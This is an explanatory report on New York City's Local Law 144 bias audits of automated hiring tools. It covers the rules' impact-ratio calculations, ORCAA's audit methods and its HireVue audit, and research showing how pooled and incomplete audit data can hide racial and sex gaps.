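# ORCAA and Bias Audits under New York City's Local Law 144

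## What does Local Law 144 require of a bias audit?

Local Law 144, a 2021 New York City law, bars employers from using certain automated tools to screen job candidates or employees up for promotion unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. In a bias audit, an independent auditor tests the tool for differences in outcome by sex and race. ORCAA, an algorithmic auditing firm founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, is one of the firms that sell these audits.

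The law covers programs that rank résumés, rate an applicant's technical skills or recommend whom to interview. An employer may keep using such a tool whatever the audit finds, but must publish the figures and tell candidates in advance. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which mainly handles consumer protection, wrote the detailed rules and enforces them.

### From passage to enforcement

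The City Council passed the bill by 38 votes to 4 on November 10, 2021, as Fortune (2021) reported. Mayor Bill de Blasio neither signed nor vetoed it, and it became law that December. The statute took effect on January 1, 2023, but did not specify how an auditor should measure bias. DCWP needed two rounds of proposals to settle that.

DCWP published its first draft of the rules on September 23, 2022 and held a hearing on November 4. It received so many comments that it planned a second hearing and postponed enforcement until April 15, 2023, according to Crowell & Moring's *NYC Delays Enforcement of Automated Employment Decision Tools Law* (2022). It published a revised draft on December 23 and held the second hearing on January 23, 2023. DCWP adopted the final rules on April 6 and postponed enforcement again, to July 5, 2023, the date given in Perkins Coie's *New York City Adopts Final Rules*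 (2023).

Under the September draft of the rules, an auditor of a tool that scores candidates would have divided a group's average score by the average of the highest-scoring group. That ratio depends on the scale of the scores. Averages of 76 and 86 give 0.88, but adding 100 points to everybody's score raises the ratio to 0.95 without changing anyone's rank. The December draft replaced the average with the share of each group that scores above the median, which stays the same when everybody's score rises by the same amount. The final rules kept that measure.

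DCWP's pages show no change to the rules since 2023. In late August 2026, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page still pointed readers to the 2023 rule and to guidance from June 2023. The rules have required a combined analysis of sex and race from the start. One website has reported that a June 2026 amendment makes this analysis compulsory, but DCWP's page does not mention the amendment. A newer statute, the New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees and keeps the 2021 definition of the tools. In November 2026, the law firm WilmerHale's overview of DCWP, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), named proposed rules on junk fees and AI chatbots. On hiring tools, it advised companies to inventory what they use.

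### Which tools count

The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers any "automated employment decision tool" (AEDT), which it defines as a computational process based on machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI whose "simplified output, including a score, classification, or recommendation" is used to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring or promotion. The definition excludes spam filters, calculators, spreadsheets and databases.

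Almost any software that a recruiter consults could be thought to "substantially assist" a decision. DCWP's rules narrow the phrase to three situations, and the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), a set of slides for auditors, gives an example of each:

1. The employer relies on the tool's output alone. Résumé software decides by itself who gets an in-person interview.
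2. The employer combines the output with other criteria and gives it more weight than any of them. Software and human reviewers both score applicants, and the software's score counts for more.
3. The employer lets the output overrule a conclusion that people or other factors had produced. Recruiters choose ten applicants to interview, and the software then strikes out those who are not a "good fit".

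Under this wording, a tool whose score counts as much as the recruiter's is not an AEDT. A scoring sheet whose criteria and weights a manager set by hand is not one either, because the rules also require that a computer choose, at least in part, the inputs and their relative importance. Both drafts of the rules also required that the model be refined through cross-validation or with separate training and testing data. DCWP dropped that requirement from the final rules, which widened the range of techniques covered.

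Software used at any stage of hiring needs an audit, whether it only decides who gets a first interview or picks the final hire. The person must have applied for a specific position, so the law doesn't cover an employer that scans a résumé bank for people to approach. The job must also have a link to the city. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guidance for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law applies if the job is at least partly in a New York City office, if the job is fully remote but attached to such an office, or if an employment agency in the city is using the tool.

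### What the employer owes, and what it risks

The duties fall on the employer or employment agency, not on the vendor that built the tool. Before using an AEDT, the employer must make sure an auditor has completed a bias audit of it within the past year. It must then post a summary of the audit, or a clearly labelled link to one, in the employment section of its website. The summary includes the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the rates and ratios, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. The employer must also post the date it began using the tool next to the summary. All of this must stay up for at least six months after the employer last uses the tool.

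The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. The notice lists the qualifications and characteristics that the tool will assess. The employer can send it by mail or e-mail or include it in the job posting, but a general notice on its website is enough. Once that notice has been up for ten business days, the employer may use the tool for any opening. The employer must also disclose what type of data it collects for the tool, where the data come from and how long it keeps them.

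The statute requires that the notice allow a candidate to request "an alternative selection process or accommodation", and the rules require instructions for doing so. But under the same rules, no employer has to provide an alternative process.

An employer that breaks the law is liable for up to $500 for a first violation and for each additional one that day, and for between $500 and $1,500 for each later violation. Each day of use without a valid audit and each failure to notify a candidate is a separate violation. If each day after the first counts as a later violation, using an unaudited tool for thirty days would cost an employer between $14,500 and $44,000. Employers face these penalties only if DCWP finds violations, and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller judged DCWP's enforcement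 "ineffective" in December 2025.

### How the auditor calculates the figures

The audit method depends on what the tool does. Some tools select which candidates move forward, and for these the auditor starts with each group's selection rate.

selection rate = candidates in the group who advance ÷ candidates in the group who applied

The auditor then compares each group with the one that does best.

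impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ highest selection rate of any group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a study of the published audits, illustrates this with 100 men and 100 women who apply for the same role. The tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, so the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The men have the higher rate, so their impact ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1. The women's is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8.

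That figure is exactly at the threshold of the four-fifths rule, under which US federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If the tool had advanced 39 women, their ratio would have been 0.78, which is below the threshold. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) describes the rule as "merely a rule of thumb" and not as the legal test for discrimination. Local Law 144 adopts the ratio from federal practice but not the threshold.

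The auditor makes the comparison three times: between the sexes, between racial and ethnic groups, and between combinations of the two, such as Black women and Asian men. The categories are those that employers already use when they report the make-up of their workforce to the EEOC. The combined comparison can bring out a gap that the others average away, as an example in the Rules of the City of New York's *Bias Audit* shows. In that example 48% of men and 47% of women advance, so the women's impact ratio is 0.979, and the lowest ratio for any racial or ethnic group is 0.84. The combined groups spread wider. Four of the fourteen are these:

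| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Asian women | 295 | 135 | 45.8% | 0.877 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

Only the last of the fourteen ratios is below 0.8, and it is based on 17 people. If the tool had selected one more of them, the ratio would have been 0.90. The rules allow the auditor to leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the summary must then explain the omission and still report the group's size and selection rate. In this example, with 2,571 applicants, the auditor could leave out the ratios for three of the fourteen groups.

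Another 250 people in the example aren't in any row because their sex or race is unknown. The auditor leaves them out of the calculation but has to state how many there are. The rules don't limit how many people can be left out for this reason.

Other tools score each candidate and leave the cut-off to the employer, so there may be no selections to count. For these tools, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of its members who score above that median. A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest group's scoring rate. In the rules' example, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit". Of the 92 men, 54.3% score above the median, compared with 44.7% of the 76 women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.82. The calculation does not use the employer's actual cut-off, which may be far above the median.

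Some tools sort candidates into classes, for instance by leadership style. The auditor then repeats the selection-rate calculation for every class.

### Which data the auditor may use

A bias audit uses historical data by default, meaning records from real use of the tool on candidates or employees. These records may come from one employer or from several that use the same tool. An employer may rely on an audit of pooled data if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool before. Under DCWP's guidance, companies can share an audit even if they are hiring for different positions, so a vendor can arrange one audit for many of its customers.

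The rules define test data as any data that are not historical, and allow their use only when there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit. DCWP has not defined that phrase and leaves the judgement to the auditor. It has also set no standards for test data, explaining that it wants to leave room for best practices to develop. When an audit uses test data, the published summary must state why the auditor did not use historical data and how the test data were generated and obtained.

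The rules give examples of which data an audit may use. An employer about to use a tool for the first time may use other employers' historical data or test data. An employment agency with six months of records, too few to support an audit, may pool them with others' records or use test data. An employer with three years of ample records may use those alone or pool them, but may not use test data.

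Many applicants decline to give their sex or race. DCWP forbids auditors to estimate the missing information, with software or otherwise. This keeps guesses out of the results but leaves more applicants whose sex or race is unknown.

### Who may carry out the audit

The rules define an independent auditor as a person or group capable of "objective and impartial judgment" on everything within the scope of the audit. They disqualify anyone who was involved in using, developing or distributing the tool. They also disqualify anyone who, at any point during the audit, is employed by the vendor or by an employer that uses the tool, or has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The September 2022 draft excluded only those involved in using or developing the tool, and the December revision added the bars on employment and financial interest.

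A vendor may still commission an audit of its own product if the auditor meets these conditions. Auditors do not need a license or any particular qualification or training, and DCWP does not approve them or keep a list of them. An employer choosing between ORCAA and a competitor therefore has to judge their competence itself.

### No passing score

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, and according to DCWP's guidance, it does not require an employer to act on a bad result. In the rules' "culture fit" example, Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33 and white men have one of 0.47. An employer that published those figures and gave the required notices would have fully complied with the law.

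An employer that complies with Local Law 144 might still be liable under other laws. Federal, state and city law prohibit discrimination in hiring whether or not software is involved, and Local Law 144 does not stop candidates from suing. DCWP checks only for the audit, the summary and the notices, and passes complaints of discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

The mandatory comparison also covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool that marks down older applicants or people with disabilities can still have every ratio in the audit close to 1. Shortly after the vote, Fortune quoted a critic who objected that late changes had reduced the bill to what federal civil rights law already required of employers.

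These requirements are a minimum. Under the statute, a bias audit "shall include but not be limited to" testing for disparate impact on the listed groups, and the rules introduce each set of calculations with "at a minimum". An auditor may add age or disability, test the cut-off the employer actually uses, or examine how recruiters use the scores, if the client will pay for it and can supply the data.

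## What does ORCAA offer, and how does it audit?

ORCAA (O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing) sells the audit that Local Law 144 requires and broader examinations of hiring tools. Cathy O'Neil founded the firm in October 2016, a month after the release of her book *Weapons of Math Destruction*, which attacks secret scoring systems that people cannot opt out of. She has a Harvard doctorate in mathematics and had worked as a professor, a hedge fund analyst and a data scientist. In Super Data Science Podcast's *Weapons of Math Destruction, Ten Years On, with Dr. Cathy O'Neil* (2026), she says the firm aims to set better standards for auditing algorithms and to help companies stay out of trouble with regulators and courts. She expected employers to come to her once they realised that their hiring software might break anti-discrimination law, but demand grew more slowly than she had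 hoped.

The idea came partly from a case O'Neil worked on for the Illinois attorney general. Using a payday lender's own records, she calculated that compulsory insurance pushed the cost of its loans above 500% a year, when the state's limit was about 36%. A judge ordered the lender to repay its customers, but nobody used her measure again. O'Neil thought that every lender should have to report it each quarter, and that employers should likewise report whether their hiring tools disadvantage women, minorities or older people. Local Law 144 introduced a limited version of this, in which the figures are yearly and leave out age.

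ORCAA lists private and public companies and government agencies among its clients, and takes a special interest in hiring, insurance, credit, education and healthcare. Besides audits, it sells training, advice on managing AI, and "cockpits", sets of measures that a client uses to monitor a running system. The city's rules disqualify anyone who took part in developing a tool from auditing it, so a firm that gives this kind of advice has to be careful about which tools it then audits.

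### The Local Law 144 service

ORCAA offers its bias audit to vendors of hiring tools and to employers that use them. It runs the calculations on Pilot, its cloud-based analysis platform, with data from a specific use of the tool being audited. A sample report on its website covers NewCo, a fictional company that screens applicants with a fictional tool called ToolX.

Pilot has what ORCAA calls a double firewall. ORCAA never sees information that identifies a candidate, and the client never sees the race or gender that the software has inferred for any individual. An employer can still learn how groups fare.

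That protection matters because many employers don't know their applicants' race or gender, and ORCAA offers to infer them. But the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection forbids such estimates in audits required by Local Law 144. An employer without demographic records must use other employers' historical data or test data instead. ORCAA's description of its Local Law 144 service includes inference and doesn't mention the ban.

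Inference can still support additional analysis, such as a rough check of whether applicants who withheld their race did worse than the rest. A cautious client would leave such estimates out of the summary it posts. The estimates also contain errors, as O'Neil acknowledges. In her car insurance example, the auditor estimates each customer's race with BIFSG, a statistical method that uses first names, surnames and addresses.

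ORCAA offers audits under Local Law 144, but no known published audit names the firm. Gerchick and colleagues identified 11 auditors behind the 44 audit reports they collected up to November 2024. Three firms other than ORCAA produced more than half of those reports. ORCAA may have carried out audits that no researcher has found, since employers post audits on their own websites and the city keeps no public collection.

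### Explainable Fairness

In its own method, ORCAA starts from the same comparison as the law and then asks whether there is a good reason for the gap. In the slide presentation *Explainable Fairness*, O'Neil (2022) set out the principle that no group should fare better than others on average unless some valid factor accounts for the difference. O'Neil, Sargeant and Appel later wrote about the framework in a law review article, *Explainable Fairness in Regulatory Algorithmic Auditing* (2024).

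The auditor first chooses which groups to compare and which outcome to measure. In hiring, the outcome might be a job offer, an interview or rejection at the résumé stage. It might also be who applied, since biased recruitment can shape the pool before any software scores it. The auditor then measures the outcome for each group. If there is a gap, the auditor looks for legitimate factors that might explain it, such as experience or a relevant credential. The auditor then measures again among people who are alike in those respects, and a large gap that remains unexplained is a problem.

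Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the tool puts forward 60% of applicants who hold a certain credential and 20% of those who don't. The rates are the same for both sexes, but 150 of the men hold the credential and only 50 of the women do.

| Applicants | Men interviewed | Women interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| With the credential | 90 of 150 (60%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Without the credential | 10 of 50 (20%) | 30 of 150 (20%) |
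| All | 100 of 200 (50%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |

A Local Law 144 audit would report only the last row, where the women's impact ratio is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6, well below four-fifths. Under Explainable Fairness, the auditor would also compare men and women within each of the first two rows, where the ratio is 1. Computer scientists call equality in the last row statistical parity, and equality within the other rows conditional statistical parity.

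The second result shows that the tool is fair only if the credential is a legitimate factor. If the job requires the credential, as nursing requires a license, the raw ratio makes a fair tool look biased. If the credential has little to do with the work, the tool excludes women for no good reason, and accounting for the credential hides that.

O'Neil intended regulators to make this decision. In her scheme, a company proposes a factor and argues for it, and the regulator then weighs the benefit against the harm. By applying the same test to a whole industry, the regulator could raise the standard over time. Her car insurance example includes a draft of such a test, for an insurer that wants to count a customer's credit-based score as a legitimate factor:

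balancing ratio = how well the factor predicts the outcome ÷ how well race predicts the factor

The outcome here is the insurer's loss ratio, or claims paid divided by premiums. O'Neil measures both parts of the test's ratio with r², the share of the variation in one quantity that another accounts for. The factor passes if the test's ratio is high enough and its denominator is low enough. The accepted factors together must also not predict race too well. She left all three thresholds blank.

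The same test can be applied to the credential. Sex accounts for 25% of the variation in who holds it, so the denominator is 0.25. The numerator should measure job performance, because a tool may favor a credential when selecting people to interview whether or not it matters on the job. If the credential accounted for 10% of the variation in performance, the balancing ratio would be 0.10 ÷ 0.25 = 0.4. Someone would still have to decide whether 0.4 is enough, and the employer would need performance records that a Local Law 144 audit doesn't require.

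ORCAA had not settled what makes a factor legitimate. In a comment on O'Neil's slides, her colleague Jacob Appel wrote that insurers would probably insist on factors such as the value of the car, and that ORCAA would have to allow them even if they were closely tied to race. He suggested requiring a clear causal link to the insurer's expenses, but added that "we need to figure this out". The California State Assembly's *Algorithm Audits* (2025), a later set of slides, shows the procedure as a flowchart in which the parties "negotiate" whether a factor is valid.

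New York's regulator, DCWP, does not judge explanations for a gap, so in a private audit the auditor and the paying client decide which ones to accept. The client has an incentive to propose factors that shrink the gap. The raw ratio is cruder, but it leaves no room for such adjustments, and a reader who sees both the raw and adjusted figures can at least ask which factors were taken into account.

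Like the law's ratio, the flowchart can also miss unequal treatment of equally qualified candidates. It ends in a finding of "fair" if the first measurement shows no large gap. Suppose that 150 of the 200 women now hold the credential, but only 50 of the 200 men do. The tool puts forward 60% of women with the credential and 20% of those without, compared with 80% and 40% of the men. Both sexes then have an interview rate of 50%, and the impact ratio is 1. An auditor who followed the flowchart would find the tool fair, even though it favors men at each level of qualification.

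### The Ethical Matrix and the HireVue audit

For a broader audit, ORCAA uses a grid it calls an Ethical Matrix, with a row for each group that has a stake in the tool and a column for each concern. The auditor asks people from each group how the tool could fail and what that would mean for them. ORCAA and the client then decide which concerns are most serious, how to test for them, and what to fix.

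One of these audits is public. In April and May 2020, before Local Law 144 existed, ORCAA examined ready-made assessments for early-career candidates from HireVue, which sells video interview software. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers this work. The software analysed recorded interview answers and performance in psychometric games, and scored candidates on eight qualities, including adaptability and teamwork. In the use case ORCAA examined, the top candidates went on to an in-person interview, the bottom ones were rejected, and a human reviewed the rest.

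ORCAA interviewed HireVue's staff, one of its customers, a fairness researcher, and organizations representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. They raised concerns beyond differences in scores, asking whether some people would struggle with the games, who would refuse the assessment, and whether candidates understood what it measured.

This approach revealed a problem that comparing scores would have missed. HireVue's software referred about 5% of videos for human review because they contained too little to score. Analysis prompted by the audit found that the rate differed between ethnic groups, largely because minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue began scoring those answers by algorithm, which closed the gap in referrals. ORCAA did not report whether the candidates did better or worse as a result.

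ORCAA reported that HireVue already checked for score differences by comparing pass rates using the four-fifths rule and a test of statistical significance, and would not release an assessment that failed both. ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It also stated that the audit did not cover HireVue's custom assessments and that the case was "not necessarily common or representative" of the company's business. ORCAA said it had accepted HireVue's word on which fixes were in place.

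HireVue (2021) quoted the favorable conclusion in a press release that January and called the case "representative". In the same release, it announced that it had stopped using visual analysis in new assessments early in 2020. HireVue made that decision before ORCAA began work, though Fortune's headline, *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021), mentioned the two together. According to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*, readers had to sign a legal agreement before they could see the eight-page audit.

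The harshest assessment came from the think tank Brookings, whose *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* called the audit "highly limited" because ORCAA had relied on HireVue's documents without analysing its data independently or testing its models. The paper also accused HireVue of misrepresenting the result. It contrasted ORCAA's work with an audit of another hiring company, Pymetrics, in which researchers from Northeastern University examined source code and data for seven models, some chosen at random. It suggested that under a clear professional standard, ORCAA's work might count as a case study rather than an audit.

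HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, defended the company in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021). She said that HireVue had been open to any type of audit and had not restricted the auditors' access, and that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single use. She said that use overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates took. O'Neil said she could not comment.

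The criticism of the press release is fair, since HireVue used the word that ORCAA had declined to use. The criticism of the method is also fair with regard to the figures, because ORCAA's conclusion about bias in the scores rested largely on HireVue's own testing. A Local Law 144 audit is stronger on the figures, since an outside auditor must calculate the ratios, but it is weaker in other respects because the auditor doesn't have to ask candidates anything or find out who never received a score.

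HireVue later used a different firm for at least some of its legal audits. DCI Consulting Group's *New York City Local Law 144 "Bias Audit" for HireVue* (2024) covers the adaptability assessment for interns and new graduates, using data from applicants across the country between 2022 and 2024. ORCAA had also considered adaptability and this type of candidate.

### O'Neil on the business of auditing

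O'Neil has long argued against the kind of standard calculation that Local Law 144 prescribes for every tool. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Frazier and O'Neil (2026) discuss why an audit cannot be a checklist and how it can create a false sense of security. O'Neil's alternative is a "cockpit" of many measures chosen for the particular system. She draws on her years in finance, where banks relied on a single figure called value at risk, and traders could make it look good by shifting risk into the extreme cases it didn't cover.

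O'Neil also doubts that voluntary audits reach the tools that most need them. In AlgorithmWatch's e-mail interview *Lawmakers should provide rule-based descriptions*, she said that her clients tended to have thoughtful algorithms, while the makers of the most destructive ones would never hire her. She told The Markup that companies' lawyers had given her a reason for avoiding audits: if an audit uncovered a problem that the company couldn't fix, the company could no longer plausibly deny knowing about it. Local Law 144 requires an audit, at least for employers that admit to using a covered tool, but they can still choose the auditor.

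That choice worries O'Neil too. She told the Super Data Science Podcast in July 2026 that some competitors "will just literally write whatever you want to hear for a fee", and that the fee is low. She has a commercial interest in saying so, and ORCAA also depends on clients' fees. She proposes that auditors publish their methods and code even when the results stay private. However, ORCAA describes its own Pilot platform as proprietary, and its public materials explain the reasoning behind its method far more fully than they explain the software.

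In the same interview, O'Neil said that ORCAA's private clients had disappeared in 2025, after Donald Trump's re-election, and that federal agencies had also stopped working with the firm. Private clients usually come because they fear regulators or lawsuits. ORCAA still works with law firms and state attorneys general. O'Neil has also founded a nonprofit, OCEAN, which offers data analysis to lawyers who could not afford her usual rates and whose clients say an algorithm has harmed them.

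## Can these audits detect discrimination?

A bias audit can reveal a large gap in a tool's results if the auditor has suitable data and knows the candidates' sex and race. Many published audits lack suitable data, this demographic information, or both. Even a reliable impact ratio below 0.8 does not prove that an employer broke the law.

### What the published audits report

Gerchick and colleagues tried to find every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching employers' careers pages, job descriptions and privacy policies, as well as auditors' websites. They archived the reports because some employers and auditors replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. The 44 reports they collected contain 116 audits, counting each combination of tool and position separately, and none of the audits dealt only with promotion.

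In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. These low ratios all came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, never from comparisons by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-White group's rate was less than four-fifths of a White group's. The rest showed no clear pattern.

The 53% is less alarming than it sounds, because a single low ratio can easily arise by chance. A full audit contains up to 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race and fourteen for the combinations), and some depend on a handful of people. Lucas Wright and colleagues found that 96% of 386 ratios from an earlier collection of 13 reports were above 0.8.

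A ratio close to 1 can also be misleading, especially when a tool passes almost everyone. The firm BABL AI audited the Harver Platform for Harver, which sells hiring assessments. Its *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025) gives selection rates of 92.6% for men and 85.0% for women, an impact ratio of 0.92 for women. But the tool rejected 15.0% of the women and only 7.4% of the men. With 187 women and 95 men, that difference falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, so it may be due to chance. The law does not require auditors to publish a significance test.

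Some auditors departed from the law's formula, which divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. An impact ratio calculated this way cannot exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1. Most of these were DCI Consulting Group's audits of HireVue tools, which did not always use the group with the highest rate as the comparison group. Using a different group can make a gap look smaller. If three groups have rates of 60%, 50% and 42%, the last group's ratio should be 0.70, but an auditor who compares it with the middle group will report 0.84.

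### Repeated results and invented scores

Several employers posted audits with identical figures. The results by sex in Pfizer's 2023 audit of HireVue tools match those in an audit that the retailer Burlington posted for interns and new graduates. Gerchick and colleagues call such cases "silent duplicates". They found these duplicates only in DCI's audits, and all but one of those audits concerned HireVue tools.

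The repetition may be legitimate, since the law lets employers share an audit of pooled data. But the researchers often could not tell how much of an employer's own data its audit contained, and a job applicant would find it at least as hard. Because of the repetition, the 116 audits also represent fewer than 116 separate tests.

Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, 16% used test data, and the researchers could not identify the source in the remaining 9%. One audit that used test data, published by Landed and Conductor AI in 2024, relied on scores from a random number generator. If an auditor draws every group's scores from the same range of random numbers, the ratios will differ from 1 only by chance, regardless of how the real tool treats people. In BABL AI's 2024 audit of an image analysis system from HackerRank, the test data gave every group the same selection rate.

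Test data can be useful if the auditor runs the actual tool on realistic applications. But without an official standard, readers have to notice for themselves when the figures have no connection to the tool.

### Candidates whose race or sex is unknown

In 83% of the audits, some candidates' race or sex was missing, and in several audits the candidates left out far outnumbered those counted. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues assumed that all the unknown candidates belonged to one group. They then calculated that group's selection rate as if the tool had rejected all of them, and again as if it had selected all of them:

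selected ÷ (known + unknown) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + unknown) ÷ (known + unknown)

When some candidates' race is unknown, the reported impact ratio could conceal a serious gap in either direction. For example, an audit might count 100 candidates from a group, of whom the tool selected 40, while the highest rate for any group is 0.45. The reported impact ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.45 = 0.89. Another 50 candidates are of unknown race. If all 50 belong to the first group and the tool rejected them, that group's selection rate is 40 ÷ 150 = 0.27 and its ratio is 0.59. If they all belong to it and the tool selected them, its rate is 90 ÷ 150 = 0.60 and its ratio is 1.33. It then has the highest rate, and the ratio for the group at 0.45 should be 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75.

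Under this assumption, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8, including those that already were. This is an extreme case, and these ratios could not all be below 0.8 at once, because the calculation assigns the same unknown candidates to each group in turn. The share fell to 28% when the researchers assumed instead that the unknown candidates had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones. They doubted that this milder assumption would hold in practice either, since people who withhold their race may differ from those who give it.

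DCWP forbids auditors from guessing anyone's race, but they could narrow the range without doing so. The tool's records show which of the unknown candidates it selected, and Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors also publish the selection rate for these candidates. Suppose the tool selected 20 of the 50 in the example. The ratio is lowest if the group includes all 30 rejected candidates and none of the 20 selected ones. The group's selection rate is then 40 ÷ 130 = 0.31, and the ratio is 0.68. The ratio is highest, at 1.11, if the group includes all 20 selected candidates and none of the rejected ones. The range is still wide, but about 40% narrower than before.

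### How pooling can hide a gap

Pooling data from different jobs can hide a gap even when every candidate's race is known. In this example, one employer or several use the same tool to fill two jobs:

| Job | White candidates selected | Black candidates selected | Black rate ÷ White rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 of 100 (80%) | 150 of 300 (50%) | 0.63 |
| B | 60 of 300 (20%) | 15 of 100 (15%) | 0.75 |
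| Both | 140 of 400 (35%) | 165 of 400 (41%) | 1.18 |

Black candidates have an impact ratio below 0.8 in both jobs. In the pooled data, they are selected at a higher rate than White candidates because most of them applied for job A, where the tool selects a larger share of both races. An audit of the pooled data would give Black candidates an impact ratio of 1 and White candidates 0.85, so neither group would fall below 0.8. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

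Pooling candidates across jobs can also create a gap that doesn't exist within any single job, if one group mostly applies for the job where the tool selects fewer people. The credential had the same effect in the Explainable Fairness example. An auditor who compares candidates within each job, as ORCAA's method would allow, avoids both mistakes.

### The pymetrics study

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Stanford, found that pooled figures had concealed gaps in practice. It analysed about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. All the applications went through pymetrics, whose online games measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in the pymetrics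 database. The model then recommended applicants who played like those employees.

The researchers counted a position as having adverse impact only if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. They also corrected for false alarms from testing many positions at once. White applicants had the highest pooled recommendation rate, 58.3%.

| Measure | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
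|---|---|---|
| Pooled recommendation rate | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| Pooled impact ratio | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |

The researchers' summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), gives 26% and 15% as shares of applicants, but in the paper they are shares of applications. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most favored group, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have passed.

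The study's data run from December 2018 to December 2022, before New York began enforcing its law. Only about 35% of the applicants who gave a country were in the United States, and about 60% of all applicants did not state their race. The study is still strong evidence that pooling can hide gaps, but it cannot show how the vendor's current models perform.

It also does not show why the gaps arose. Sarah Bana, one of the study's lead authors, guessed in an interview (Smith, 2026, in *Q&A*) that behavior in the games acts as a proxy for race. She added that the employees pymetrics used to train its models were probably not very diverse.

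Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published a pooled analysis that found no gap large enough to prompt legal scrutiny, and Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled the data. Harver has also published a favorable Local Law 144 audit of the pymetrics assessments, BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results*. Harver writes in the introduction that men, women and candidates of various races have "nearly equal chances of advancing". This could be true on average even if some positions still have large gaps, or Harver may have improved the models since 2022.

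Auditors have a good reason to pool jobs with few applicants, because the ratios for those jobs are unreliable. Bommasani and colleagues left out positions with fewer than 30 applicants of known race, and their results for Black applicants cover only 772 of the 1,746 positions. Auditors can still report large jobs separately. The researchers recommend that auditors measure each position. They note that New York's guidance does not address the difference between doing this and pooling, and its worked example appears to pool all the data.

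Pooling also makes an audit less useful to someone who wants to sue. A published ratio can give an applicant a starting point. Bommasani and colleagues write that evidence of adverse impact may be enough to open an investigation and can carry weight in court, although it does not necessarily make the employer's conduct illegal. The employer may be able to justify the practice, and the researchers could not tell whether a fairer model would have served the employer equally well. But US guidelines assess discrimination job by job, so the applicant needs figures for the job in question rather than pooled ones. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62% of the audits.

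### Scores and the cut-off

When a tool only scores candidates, the law compares the share of each group that scores above the median. But employers often interview far fewer than half of their applicants, and a gap between groups may appear only near the top. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. Their scoring rates are equal, so both impact ratios are 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, 17 men and 3 women, the women's impact ratio at that cut-off is 0.03 ÷ 0.17 = 0.18.

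This can happen whenever one group's scores are more spread out than another's. Even if both groups have the same median, the more varied group will have more people at the very top and bottom. A high cut-off then favors that group, and a low one favors the other.

In *Local Law 144* (2023), Filippi, Zannone and colleagues at Holistic AI, which sells these audits, proposed two measures that cover every possible cut-off. For both, the auditor calculates a group's impact ratio as if the employer rejected the lowest-scoring 1% of candidates, then the lowest 2%, and so on. The first measure, AucDI, is the average of these ratios. The second, PfDI, is the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. An auditor who knows roughly how selective employers are can give the likelier cut-offs more weight.

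A test of the measures used scores for 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company that had trained ten models and used 50 out of 100 as its cut-off. Comparing results by sex and by ethnicity for each model gave 20 cases. In 16 of them, the median and the real cut-off agreed on whether any group's impact ratio was below 0.8. In three, a group fell below 0.8 at the real cut-off but not at the median, and in one, a group fell below 0.8 only at the median.

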